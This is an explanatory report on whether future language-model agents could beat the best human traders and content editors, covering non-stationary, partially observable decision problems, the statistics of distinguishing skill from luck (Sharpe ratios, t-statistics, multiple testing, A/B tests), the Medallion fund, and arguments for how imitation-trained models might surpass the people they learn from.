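# Can language models outperform the best humans at trading, content distribution and other changing, partly hidden tasks?

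## The forecast and the tasks it covers

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Companies train these programs further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions, and sell them under names such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models already do well at exams, programming and mathematics. People who follow the field disagree about whether they will also outperform humans at work where facts are missing and the situation keeps changing.

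One forecast is that future language models will outperform even the best humans at tasks where data is plentiful but conditions keep changing and some important information is hidden. The main example is trading in financial markets. The other is content distribution, which means choosing what to publish and which item to show to each person. Because the forecast is about future models, a model losing to a good trader today does not refute it, though a long run of such losses would count against it.

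An environment is non-stationary when its regularities change over time, making past data a worse guide. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, gives the example of a trading system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates. Holding long-dated bonds was profitable throughout that period, so the system may learn just to hold them. When rates start to rise, it still carries out this policy competently, but the policy no longer maximises risk-adjusted returns.

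Information is incomplete when the decision-maker cannot see everything that determines the outcome, such as a rival's intentions or a reader's true interests. This broad definition includes cases that game theorists classify separately as "imperfect information", such as the hidden cards in poker.

### Who has made the prediction, and who denies it

By 2022, AI scenarios included hedge funds that trade by running ever larger models on world news and large amounts of historical data. Most of the debate since then has been about a narrower skill, forecasting events, with trading expected to come next.

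Scott Alexander comes closest to the full claim in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He extends the trend in scores on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and projects that AI systems will be well beyond the best human forecasters by mid-2027. If the trend holds, he expects finance to change first. He also suggests, as his most speculative point, that AI may have a special advantage in finance because the field is self-contained and rich in data. At the time of the post, he thought the contest between AI and humans was too close to call, with AI perhaps very slightly ahead in finance and humans very slightly ahead in everything else.

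Others have predicted when AI will match top human forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a podcast exchange in which the statistician Nate Silver said it would take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Soon after Alexander's post, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's own test, and superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. On that test, Cowen's estimate was much closer than Silver's.

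Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny the forecast most clearly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that in many areas much of the error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that trained people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts these among predictions that events have falsified or soon will. Alexander is more respectful, calling the prediction about forecasting a great test case, and expects a decisive answer within two years.

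Both cases are close to the tasks in question but don't match them exactly. Getting someone to watch one more video takes very little persuasion, so a limit on persuading people against their interests would not affect most content distribution. A limit on predictability does not by itself protect the human lead in trading, since a trader needs only a small edge over other traders, repeated many times. It is also hard to tell how close anyone is to the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* discusses a comparison in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, improved on a simple model of box-office takings by only 6%. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the simple model already included the number of screens showing each film and the volume of Google searches for it, and the comparison used a logarithmic scale, on which 6% can mean a good deal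 of money.

Another doubt is whether language models can keep up with change. LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) reported that GPT-4, whose knowledge stopped at a fixed date, could not fully account for the evolving nature of world events, even with background information in its prompt. The article concluded that AI was unlikely to take over predictive jobs soon. Denev, interviewed in *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, similarly says that language models in finance train on data reaching as far back as possible, much of which may no longer be relevant, and "can't really adapt". In the scenario *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, AI advances enormously in other respects, but models in the early 2030s are still "roughly human-level" on long tasks with ambiguous measures of success, and people still make the real strategic decisions.

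### Language model agents and specialised algorithms

The forecast is about language model agents, since a chatbot that answers one question and stops cannot trade. An agent is a language model that repeatedly receives observations, chooses actions and receives their results, usually through software tools. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the data, the tools, a memory and limits on what the model may do. In trading, for example, the harness might pass the model the latest prices and its current holdings. The model replies with a request to look up a company's accounts, and the harness fetches them. The model then replies with an order to buy, and the harness checks the order against a risk limit and sends it to the exchange. The loop then begins again with new prices.

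Alexander asked a forecasting agent from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the agent had started three subordinate agents and collected material from 16 websites. After five minutes it returned an estimate of 7% with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. The 2023 complaint about a fixed knowledge date largely doesn't apply to this kind of agent, since it can look up this morning's news. Denev's complaint is harder to avoid, because the model still interprets new facts in ways it learned from old text, and those ways may be out of date.

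Specialised algorithms are a separate case. Brunnermeier distinguishes language model agents, whose picture of the world comes from human writing and whose behaviour depends on instructions and tools, from what he calls autonomous optimisers, which maximise an explicit objective. His example of an optimiser is a trader that uses Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much long-run reward to expect from each action in each situation. Such a program may have no data except prices and its own past profits, and it cannot read a central bank's statement.

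Much of the research on "AI trading" studies optimisers rather than language models. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) traces the path from early programs that followed fixed rules to machine learning systems that place orders and adjust to market conditions. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) address almost the same question as this report, asking when AI trading outperforms humans and what limits its advantage. But their AI learns from rewards (reinforcement learning) and competes with humans who observe private signals and reason strategically. If that kind of trader won, it would show that machines can outperform humans at trading, but not that language models can.

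The two categories can overlap. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten points out that in high-frequency trading, where programs trade within tiny fractions of a second, neither people nor language models would place the orders themselves. Both would use ordinary fast algorithms, and a language model would win by writing better ones and understanding the market better. This would support the forecast, provided the model designed the algorithms.

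### One decision by a trader, one by a distributor

A fund manager might have to decide, three weeks before a retailer reports its results, whether to buy or sell its shares, how many, and how quickly. She can see the share price, recent trades, the company's past accounts, the news, and perhaps some purchased data on card spending. She cannot see the actual sales figures, what other investors believe, or how many of them will have to sell if the price drops.

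Some feedback arrives within seconds, as the price moves after her order. The company's results come three weeks later, but even they may not show whether she was right, because the shares may rise on a poor report if investors had feared worse. Meanwhile, other traders take a large purchase as a sign that the buyer knows something, so they raise their prices before she has finished buying. HKUST Business School Magazine explains that informed investors may therefore profit most when the market absorbs their private information gradually.

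A trader who knew tomorrow's news would still have to predict how other investors would respond to it. After the Brexit vote, for example, Britain's domestically focused FTSE 250 index fell for only two trading days and then began a bull market that lasted a couple of years, according to The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket*. Jerry Bell, Victor Haghani and James White of the investment firm Elm Wealth designed a game in which people and language models see the next day's news before they bet on its effects. In the version that Advisor Perspectives' *Do AIs Good Traders Make Good Traders Better* (2026) describes, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok see the same headlines as the human players, without knowing how markets moved, and all players submit sealed bets at the same time. Because the game uses past prices, players do not have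 to account for the effect of their own bets on the market, as a fund manager would.

Now take an editor at a video service who decides which of several new programmes to put at the top of the home page. He observes what each viewer has watched, where they stopped, and how similar programmes have done. He cannot see what viewers would value on reflection, what mood they are in tonight, or what a rival service will release on Friday. His choice covers the order of the items, the title and picture on each, and the hour of release. (On large platforms a recommendation system, software that selects and orders items for each user, makes most of these choices.)

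The editor sees clicks within minutes but learns only after months whether viewers were satisfied and renewed their subscriptions, and by then thousands of other choices have also affected the result. People also respond to what the editor promotes. Viewers tire of a format, producers make more of whatever reached the top last month, and competitors copy it. The editor's success therefore weakens the pattern that produced it, much as the fund manager's buying raises the price of an underpriced asset.

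### The problem in formal terms

Decision theorists have a standard model for choices of this kind, the partially observable Markov decision process. It has four main ingredients:

- states, which are complete descriptions of the situation, including the hidden parts (the retailer's true sales, other investors' positions);
- actions, among which the decision-maker chooses at each step;
- observations, which depend on the state but do not reveal it fully;
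- rewards, which depend on the state and the action (profit, or a viewer's continued subscription).

Two sets of probabilities connect them. One gives the chance that state *s* changes to state *s′* after action *a*, and the other gives the chance of each observation *o* in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Since the decision-maker cannot see the state, she keeps a belief *b*, a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every observation:

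*b′(s′)* = P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b(s)* ÷ P(*o* | *b*, *a*)

The sum moves the old belief forward in time to allow for changes in the state. The first factor weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add to one. The best action is the one with the highest expected total reward given the belief. Sometimes that means giving up some immediate reward to gain information, as when a trader places a small order to see how the market responds.

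A small example shows how change affects evidence. Suppose public interest in a topic is either rising or falling, and a publisher considers the two equally likely at first. Each day's traffic figures indicate the correct direction 60% of the time. One favourable signal raises the probability that interest is rising from 50% to 60%. If the direction is fixed, a second favourable signal multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, to 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

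If the state has a 10% chance of switching after the first signal and before the second, the publisher's estimate falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% in that time. The second signal then raises it to (0.58 × 0.6) ÷ (0.58 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.4), or 67%. The first signal counts for less because the state may have changed since it arrived.

The gap of two percentage points widens as data accumulate. Ten favourable signals in a row bring the probability to 98% if the state is fixed. If the state can switch with 10% probability before each new signal, they bring it to 82%, and no run of favourable signals, however long, can lift it above about 83%. Someone who treats a changing state as fixed will be nearly certain when she should have real doubts, and will bet far too much. The data in these tasks are therefore less useful than their volume suggests, for machines and people alike. More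 signals per day would help, but adding signals from last year would do little.

The example is easier than real publishing because the publisher knows the 10% switching rate. When the rate is known, the problem is solved in principle, since anybody can apply the formula and a computer can apply it faster. In markets and media, the rates drift and new states appear that nobody had listed. Brunnermeier distinguishes two situations. In the first, two traders may share the same account of what moves interest rates and disagree only because they have seen different information. In the second, a person's description of the problem omits a contingency entirely, which is a deeper kind of ignorance than giving it a low probability. The formula can handle the first situation but not the second, so the forecast requires language models to be better than people at dealing with missing contingencies,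 not just faster.

### Tasks with answers that can be checked

Mathematics and programming lack most of these difficulties. A proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof, and a programmer can run code against tests. These checks are quick and their results stay true. A valid proof, for example, remains valid after other mathematicians read it. Developers can therefore let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

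Board games offer the same advantage to a greater degree. Go is hard because the number of possible continuations is enormous, but both players see the whole board and the rules never change. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and after three days it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. No one can practise trading this way, because a simulator would have to include the other traders and their reactions, which a replay of old prices does not.

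Markets and video platforms measure the outcomes of decisions, not their quality. A trade can make or lose money whether or not the decision behind it was sound. Some outcomes also arrive too late to be of much use for training. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had models rank 30 technology ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while fundraising was still under way, so the models could not have memorised the results. This was a fair test of judgement, but it provided only 30 outcomes to learn from.

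### The judgement still left to people

Machines have long outperformed people at some narrow parts of these tasks. Computers execute most fast trades, and ranking software orders most of the feeds people scroll through, both at speeds no human could match. But these are specialised algorithms built for goals that people set. People still decide which trading strategies to run, how much money to commit, and when to switch a program off because the market has changed. In media, they decide what to commission and what the ranking software should maximise.

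The open question is whether a general language model can make those decisions better than the best person would. *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* gives early evidence from the trading firm Optiver, which gave language models tests and simulated trading games that it uses with its interns. The models could calculate a fair value, spot situations in which a better-informed trader might take advantage of them, and explain how a market maker earns the gap between buying and selling prices. In many areas they performed about as well as the interns, who are far from the best traders in the world. Their errors clustered in complex cases such as pricing around elections and data releases, when past prices are least useful for estimating current ones.

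## What would count as beating the best humans

A claim that AI has "beaten humans" means little unless it specifies which humans. A model that trades as well as Optiver's interns may still be much worse than the people who train those interns. Four groups are worth separating: the average participant, the typical professional, the best individual or firm, and the best human using AI.

### Four groups of opponents

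A program needs no skill to beat the average active investor in the stock market. It can buy an index fund, which holds every share in proportion to the company's size, and never trade again. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's return. An index fund earns nearly that return at very low cost. Investors who trade actively pay more, so on average they earn less than the fund.

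The typical professional may not be much harder to beat. Fortune's *Can you beat the stock market* (2012) describes older studies of mutual fund managers, which found either that the managers cannot outperform the market or that they outperform it by too little to benefit their shareholders. These studies cover funds sold to the public, so they provide little evidence about the best private firms. But if they are right, a language model that just buys an index fund already matches many professionals.

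The forecast compares language models with the best individual or firm. In content distribution, this might be the editor with the best record of commissioning hits, or the team behind a very successful recommendation system.

The best human using AI is the hardest opponent, because she gets better whenever the models do. She can always copy the model's answer, so she does worse than the model alone only if she overrides its good decisions or takes too long to approve them. In practice, a firm needs to know whether it would earn more without her.

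Bridgewater, a large hedge fund firm, runs funds of both kinds. According to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*, its fund that relies mainly on machine learning gained 11% in 2025, while its flagship Pure Alpha II gained 34%. But Pure Alpha II returned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024, so a comparison in an earlier year might well have favoured the machine-learning fund. The two funds may also have taken very different risks.

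### The Medallion fund

The best-known candidate for best human trader is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year on that measure, according to *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). A book review from AIER, an American economics institute, gives the average after fees as 39.1%. The fund charged 5% of assets each year plus 20% of profits, and raised the profit share to 44% in 2002.

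The returns come from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* and The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, which puts the fund's trading profits at $100 billion, give similar figures, but both discuss the book, so they don't independently confirm it. AIER calls the calculations in Zuckerman's appendix outlandish but consistent with earlier accounts. Some details conflict. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives a return of 25% after fees for 2016, but Whyte reports more than 29% after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018.

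Bradford Cornell, a finance professor whose paper Whyte discusses, calculated that $100 growing at Medallion's returns before fees would have become about $399 million over the 31 years. The same sum in the American stock market would have become $1,910. An investor who correctly predicted every month whether shares or Treasury bills would do better, and held the better one, would have ended with $331,288. No investor could have earned the $399 million, because Medallion charges fees and Renaissance pays profits out, keeping the fund at about $10 billion. At the return after fees, 39.1% a year, $100 would have become about $2.8 million if investors could have left their profits in the fund.

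This "best human" is a team running algorithms. Bloomberg Businessweek counts dozens of PhDs among the staff, and Medallion holds thousands of short-term positions at once. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. No one could exploit so small an edge across millions of trades by hand.

People still decide how far to trust the programs. Peter Brown, who runs Renaissance, told a US Senate hearing that many institutions had "failed after putting too much trust in their models", according to Accounting Today's *Renaissance avoided more than 6 billion tax senators say*. He had a reason to stress the danger because he was defending financial products that the firm described as protection and Senate investigators linked to tax avoidance.

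Medallion also shows why a percentage return should be reported with the amount invested. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that funds with a good idea often accept more money and then become less profitable. Renaissance closed Medallion to outside capital in 1993. Renaissance's two funds for outside investors follow other strategies and gained 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, when Medallion gained 76%. A model that doubles $10,000 in a year has a higher return than Medallion, but it hasn't shown that it could match Medallion's returns with as much money.

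A hedge fund consultant quoted by Whyte thinks Medallion should be compared not with ordinary funds but with high-speed trading firms such as Hudson River Trading. He sees it as a technology business, where spending more on researchers, computers and data buys a larger edge. If so, a contest between Medallion and a model with public news and a small budget would largely measure the difference in resources.

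### Benchmark return, alpha and the Sharpe ratio

Zuckerman told Whyte that people overlook how much Medallion gains from being able to borrow heavily and cheaply. Borrowing to invest magnifies both gains and losses, so a high return may reflect large risks as well as skill. Investors use three measures to separate skill from risk.

Suppose a fund manager earns 15% in a year when the share index earns 12% and cash, the risk-free alternative, earns 4%. Her benchmark return is what a simple alternative, here the index, would have earned over the same period. She has beaten it by three percentage points.

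Alpha is the part of a return that market movements and other known risk factors don't explain. If her shares typically move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, the market explains a return of 4 + 1.2 × (12 − 4) = 13.6%. Her alpha is therefore 1.4 percentage points, and the rest of her lead over the index came from taking more market risk.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return, normally per year. Volatility is the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary around their average. If these figures are typical of her record and her volatility is 22%, her ratio is (15 − 4) ÷ 22 = 0.5. For an index with a volatility of 15%, the ratio is (12 − 4) ÷ 15 = 0.53. She has beaten the index with positive alpha, but an investor who borrowed at 4% to buy more of the index could have earned slightly more than she did at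 the same volatility.

Borrowing at the risk-free rate does not change the Sharpe ratio, because it multiplies excess return and volatility by the same factor. This makes the ratio useful for comparing traders who borrow different amounts. But the ratio can be misleadingly high for a strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss, if the record ends before such a loss occurs.

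### How long skill takes to detect

A trader with no skill can have several good years. To judge whether luck explains a record, statisticians calculate a t-statistic, which is the average excess return divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error that chance produces in the average). By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as significant, because a trader with no skill would get a value at least that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

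The standard error is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of observations. It follows, as Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, explain, that the t-statistic equals the Sharpe ratio times the square root of that number. With an annual Sharpe ratio, the relevant number is years:

*t* ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

The table applies this rule to traders with different true Sharpe ratios. Seventeen days is roughly the length of the first Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between language models.

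| True annual Sharpe ratio | Expected *t* after 17 days | Years until expected *t* is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |

The periods in the last column are longer because a skilled trader can also be unlucky. After four years, a trader with a true ratio of 1 has only about an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2.

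These periods are for showing that a trader is better than nothing. It usually takes longer to show that a model is better than an excellent human. Suppose the human's true ratio is 2, the model's is 2.5, and their returns are uncorrelated. The gap is 0.5, and because both records contain luck, the uncertainty in the gap is √2 times that in either record. The expected t-statistic for the difference reaches 2 after 32 years, long after the developer would have withdrawn the model.

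The rule also assumes that one period's return gives no clue to the next. If good months tend to follow good months, annualising a monthly Sharpe ratio in the usual way, by multiplying it by √12, overstates it. With a correlation of 0.2 between successive months, the formula in Benhamou and colleagues reduces an apparent annual ratio of 1 to 0.83, and the four years become almost six. (The paper's verbal summary gets the direction of this effect backwards.)

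Markets also change, which is a harder problem. *A statistical significance story in finance* argues that people in finance care little about the 5% threshold because it depends on a stable underlying process, which markets don't have. A 16-year record may show that someone was skilled on average over those years without showing whether the skill still works.

Making more decisions can shorten the wait. Suppose a trader is right 50.75% of the time, as Mercer allegedly said of Medallion, and every trade is an independent bet that wins or loses the same amount. The expected t-statistic reaches 2 after about 18,000 trades. A firm making millions of trades could reach that number quickly, but a fund manager who makes 100 decisions a year would need about 178 years. Real trades provide less evidence than independent bets because a hundred purchases of technology shares on the same morning may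 all succeed or fail together.

### Picking the winner afterwards

If eight models enter a contest and each has an independent 50% chance of making a profit, the chance that all eight fail is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. At least one therefore makes a profit 99.6% of the time, so it is almost certain before trading begins that journalists will be able to report that an AI made money in the contest.

Luck alone can also give the winner a superb score over such a short period. If none of the eight has any skill, the best of them will on average finish 17 days with an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 6.6, which few investors would believe if a fund reported it.

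The same thing happens when researchers test many strategies on past data. Slides by Harvey (2015) show 200 randomly generated series of returns, all with a true average of zero. The best has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91, which would look like good evidence of skill without the other 199. *Week 10*, a set of course slides on testing strategies, approximates the best ratio that chance will produce as √(2 log *N* ÷ *T*) per period, for *N* strategies over *T* periods. For Harvey's example this gives about 1.1 a year, close to the 1 in his slides.

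The remedy is to count the attempts. *Backtesting* notes that a t-statistic of 3 is highly significant for a single test but may not be after accounting for other tests, and that researchers have tried at least 316 factors to explain share returns. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the probability of a chance result by the number of tests. For a t-statistic of 3, this raises the probability from about 0.27% to 85% across 316 tests. The correction is strict, especially when the tests overlap. CFA Institute (2016) describes a related method that produces a "haircut Sharpe ratio", cutting low ratios by more than high ones. But a correction works only if researchers disclose their failures, and many report only the strategy that worked.

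Choosing the human opponent after seeing the results creates the same bias in the other direction. cash.ch's *Diese Top-Hedgefonds lieferten Renditen von über 30 Prozent* lists a fund that gained 55.1% in 2025 and mentions another that lost 40%. With so many funds, some will have a spectacular year by luck, so requiring a model to beat whichever fund came first would be unfair. Medallion is a better opponent because its reputation rests on three decades of results.

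### Faster answers from A/B tests

Content distributors can often measure an improvement far sooner than traders can. They can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. Half the users might see a home page arranged by an editor, while the other half see one arranged by a model. Both groups use the service on the same days, with the same news and the same competing releases, so a change in public mood affects both. A trader's good year, by contrast, may be due entirely to market conditions.

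Suppose 2.0% of users click on the top item under the editor, and the model raises the rate to 2.1%. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.021 × 0.979] ÷ 0.001²

which comes to about 315,000. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that two equally good versions would appear different in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A platform with ten million visitors a day could fill both groups with about 6% of one day's visitors. It would be wise to run the test for longer, since people behave differently at weekends and may click on a new arrangement only because it is new.

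Platforms can also select changes that only looked better by chance. A company that tests hundreds of useless changes at the 5% significance level will find several that appear to help. But it can repeat a promising test the next week with new users, while a trader cannot repeat last year's market.

### When more clicks are the wrong result

Even a precise measurement of clicks may not show whether the model achieved what the service wants. The model might have raised the click rate by giving a programme a title that oversells it. Viewers would click, feel cheated after ten minutes and trust the next recommendation less. The company would count this as a success, and a larger sample would make it more confident in that mistaken conclusion.

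Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure. Suppose the misleading titles reduce the share of subscribers who renew each month from 95.0% to 94.9%. Detecting this with the same significance and power takes about 750,000 people in each group, more than twice as many as for the clicks, and the company has to wait for their renewal dates. Until then, it has to keep the groups on separate versions, which delays any improvement for half of them. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to optimise for clicks or viewing time and hope that satisfaction follows.

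This problem is smaller in trading, because profit after costs is close to what traders want. Winning on clicks shows only that a content model is better at getting clicks. To show that it is better than the best editor, it would have to win on a goal the editor was also trying to achieve.

### A convincing test

A convincing test has to use outcomes that nobody knew until after the model's training ended. Otherwise the model may benefit from knowledge of later events in its training data, a problem called look-ahead leakage. The safest approach is to record each decision before the outcome occurs.

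The test should also deduct realistic trading costs. If a trader is right 50.75% of the time and each trade gains or loses 1%, her average profit is 0.015% of the amount traded. Fees and unfavourable prices totalling 0.02% would make this a loss. Harvey suspects that very low execution costs are one reason for Medallion's success, and Cornell notes that the fund's reported returns are calculated after trading costs. A simulation that fills every order at the last quoted price doesn't test how well a trader keeps these costs down, which is a large part of the job.

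The human opponents should be named people with track records, chosen before the test starts, and they should have the same data, software and capital as the model. Whether they may use AI depends on whether the test is meant to compare the model with unaided human judgement or to find out if a person can still improve on the model alone. Running both versions would avoid much of the argument over which rule to use.

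The organisers should publish the rules in advance, including the length of the contest, the measure of success, the limits on borrowing and the number of models and prompts they will try. They should then report every entrant's results. The entrants also have to make enough independent decisions to distinguish skill from luck, so many small bets across different markets are better evidence than a few large bets on the same theme.

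Finally, the test should cover several market conditions. Situational Awareness, a technology-focused hedge fund, had grown to $45 billion before it lost 67% in July 2026, when falling semiconductor shares hit a portfolio that relied heavily on borrowed money. *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (News Anyway, 2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, contrasts it with the algorithmic funds that made money that month. Among them, Renaissance's Institutional Equities fund gained 9.2%, which brought its return for the year to 4.5%. The same fund would have finished with a loss of about 4% if a contest had ended in June.

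## The argument that language models will win, premise by premise

The forecast rests on four premises about future language models:

1. The information that decides the outcome reaches the model.
2. The model turns that information into better judgements than the best person.
3. It keeps doing so as conditions change.
4. Its advantage survives the response of rivals.

The earlier example of the retailer's shares shows why the argument needs all four premises. If the fund manager noticed the decisive clue while walking round the shops, a model that never receives it will lose however well it reasons. If the model has every clue but misjudges them, she can beat it with the same data. A model that judges them well this year will start losing when shoppers change their habits, unless it adapts. If other traders use the same model, they may push the price up before it has finished buying the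 shares.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that they all hold is only 41%. But each premise compares the model with a person who also lacks facts, whose knowledge also goes out of date, and who also faces competitors. A model can win with slightly worse information if its judgement is much better.

### Whether the deciding information reaches the model

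The best reason to expect this is how much a model can read. The FutureSearch agent consulted 212 sources in five minutes, and a firm can give a model the same purchased data that its human traders use. Combining people's records also helps. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Tom Cunningham, 2023) describes a mathematical model in which two people see different parts of the world and write down everything they see. In that model, a computer that learns from both records is better informed than either person.

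The same mathematics gives the best reason for doubt. If people write down only some of what they see, the model will on average do worse than they do on questions the record doesn't cover. In trading, the missing part may be the most valuable, because a trader who publishes a profitable method helps her competitors copy it. An editor has less need to keep secrets, but he may never write down what he learned from watching a test audience get bored.

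Some information doesn't exist until someone acts to obtain it. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built SMB Bench, a simulation in which a language model buys stock for a produce wholesaler over 90 days. When a product runs out, the sales records don't show how many more customers wanted it, so a model that takes the records literally will order too little again. Similarly, a video service has few clicks on a programme it never promoted. An agent can get the missing information by experimenting, for instance by stocking more for a week, but not by reading more.

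More generally, Lars Kotthoff, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, doesn't expect AI to manage portfolios much better than today's methods do. In an interview with Shulman (2026), *A Conversation with Professor Lars Kotthoff*, he predicts that investors will still lack some of the information they need. But human managers will lack it too, so this limits what anyone can earn and doesn't give people an advantage over models.

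### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Language models learn from text that people wrote, but Cunningham gives five reasons why a computer trained purely to imitate humans could outperform them.

The simplest source of human error is noise. People give different answers to the same question, and one person may answer differently on different days. A model that always gives the average answer avoids these random errors.

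Another is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts what someone would write about bonds learns mostly from people who follow bonds. It can therefore sound like a specialist in every field. This fails where the people who write most about a subject are the least accurate, as Cunningham suspects of conspiracy theories and partisan politics. Stock tips may be another example.

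A model can also interpolate, or fill in the gaps between what different people know. Suppose one shop assistant has worked only in warm weeks, and knows that the shop sells 8,000 ice creams a week with a discount and 4,000 without one. Her colleague has worked only in discount weeks, and knows that sales fall to 6,000 when the weather is cold. Neither has seen a cold week without a discount. If the two effects add together, the discount adds 4,000 sales and warm weather adds 2,000, so a model with both assistants' records can predict sales of 2,000 for a cold week without a discount.

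Fourth, a computer may have better priors, which are a learner's initial assumptions about which patterns to expect. Cunningham imagines a model that learns from astronomical records and finds a cycle no astronomer had noticed. He has no clear example from language models, but research going back to the 1950s found that simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few measurements.

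The last reason is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't explain. An editor may recognise a good title immediately but struggle to write one. A model that has learned to predict the editor's reactions could generate thousands of titles and keep the one it predicts the editor would like best. Cunningham cites Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may not have been aiming for the same standard.

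Cunningham also distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". A model might have a smaller error than the typical person, than the average of everyone's answers, or than the best single person. The forecast requires the last of these. He thinks a model could easily achieve all three by removing noise and combining expertise. Beating whichever person is closest on each question would be harder, since that would take interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. But this was mostly theory in 2023, when he found little evidence of superhuman performance by imitators. Many tests could not have revealed it, because they treated human answers as the correct ones.

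Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea with chess. They trained small networks to predict the next move in human games, and capped the rating of the players whose games each network learned from. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, provided they nearly always played the move with the highest predicted probability. This works like a majority vote, in which a blunder that one player in ten would make loses to the sound move that the other nine would make. A network that chose moves in the same proportions as the humans could not beat the best of them, because its average score would be the average of theirs.

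The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training games. The failure matters because the forecast is about beating the best people in the world rather than mediocre ones.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model can outperform the people it learns from when those people make different mistakes. They created 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned from the experts' writing and then answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts who knew a fact gave the same answer and the others were wrong in different ways. But as Abreu and colleagues point out, real non-experts often share misconceptions. A model then has to rely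 on specialisation, which works only if people write more about the subjects they understand.

### What removing noise gains

Suppose an analyst's estimates of a retailer's sales growth are on average one percentage point too high, and vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of two points. Her mean squared error, the average squared gap between estimate and truth, is

bias² + noise² = 1² + 2² = 5

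If a model averages the estimates of a great many such analysts, and their random errors are independent, those errors cancel out and the mean squared error falls from 5 to 1. The remaining 1 comes from the bias they all share, which averaging cannot remove. An exceptional analyst with no bias and a random error of 0.8 points would have a mean squared error of 0.64, so she would still beat the model's average.

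The gain is smaller if the random errors tend to go in the same direction, for example because the analysts read the same newspapers.

| Analysts averaged | Mean squared error if random errors are independent | Mean squared error if they have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3 |

Noise seems to be a large part of human error in practice. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, and this included training designed to reduce bias. This supports the prediction that language models will win, since software can apply the same procedure thousands of times without getting tired or distracted.

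But traders have to beat the market price, which already combines many people's judgements. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. If share prices work the same way as prediction markets, a trader who removes the noise from her own estimate may only reach the current price. An editor usually chooses programmes without anything like a market price to draw on, so there should be more noise left to remove.

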